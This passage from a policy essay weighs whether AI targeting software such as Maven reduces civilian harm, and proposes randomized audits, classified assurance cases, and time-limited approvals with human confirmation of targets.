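Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". That could plausibly be true, since software can monitor the edges of a video while people watch the middle, compare every target with earlier images, and search more records than any analyst could read.

The best data concern these individual tasks. The best software in the Air Force's DASH 3 experiment planned more reliably than people, a language model helped Wikipedia editors find contradictions, and the agency that runs Maven's image recognition says its models at least match human performance. These results make a benefit plausible, but none of them measures civilian harm, and no public study shows that a force harmed fewer people because it used AI.

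Better detection can also either protect civilians or endanger them. Maven detected a shepherd on drone video faster than an analyst did, which could help stop a strike. At Barisha, the same ability to notice what people had missed led to an attack on farm workers. The outcome depends on whether the force treats a newly found person or vehicle as a reason to pause or as another target.

A force could test the claim directly when it introduces a new check. If it can't equip every headquarters at once, it could choose the order by lottery and have independent auditors count the wrong targets on each headquarters' approved list before any strikes. The lottery would make it unlikely that looser rules or harder targets were concentrated in either the group with the check or the group still waiting for it. If the check cut the share of wrong targets from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, auditing about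 2,300 targets in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of showing the reduction. Auditors would need to examine more targets if errors cluster by headquarters, as they would if one headquarters had a bad database.

### Secrecy and urgency

Military officials could object that a full assurance case would reveal too much and take too long. There is good reason not to publish sensor limits or the sites on a target list, but cleared testers, inspectors and members of Congress can still read a classified assurance case. Their independence matters more when the case is secret, because outsiders can't check the work.

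The Pentagon can also publish findings about specific strikes. In a report that Congress required, now online, it accepts that two US attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The report leaked before it became public, so it is not a good example of openness, but it shows that the department can assess and count civilian deaths. A similar report could say in how many strikes AI proposed the target, and how many of those were mistakes, without describing how the software works.

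Urgency is a stronger objection when a slow approval process can get people killed, as when a drone is approaching a base. In a memorandum on counter-drone systems signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told officials to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Where tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials can grant time-limited approvals while the remaining paperwork continues.

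Parts of that approach would suit targeting software. A time-limited approval would let the force use the software while testers collect more evidence, and would lapse if they didn't. Other parts would work badly. The memorandum requires only a light review for systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors. If officials treated targeting software the same way, they would give the least attention to the stage at which the Minab error entered. To adapt the approach, they would also have to count a new batch of target records as a material change, even though the program that reads them stays the same.

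Most of the work can take place before a war. Devitt wants people to set limits on autonomous weapons in advance because training can speed up some responses, but not reflective judgment, which is slow. The proposal suits planned strikes on fixed sites even better, because analysts may have years to check a site such as a barracks. Investigators can also compare written limits with what happened.

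An assurance case could save time. Kapusta and colleagues point out that developers now have to repeat tests and write several versions of the same report for separate reviews. Their framework lets one test result support several claims. The first assurance case would still take a lot of work, and officials facing a deadline may be tempted to copy an old case and change the name of the system.

If a war starts before the evidence is complete, the commander can approve only the uses that the existing evidence supports and give each approval an expiry date. Software with untested records could help analysts find sites that have changed, but a person would have to confirm the present use of each proposed target from a separate source, so there would be fewer strikes on the first day.
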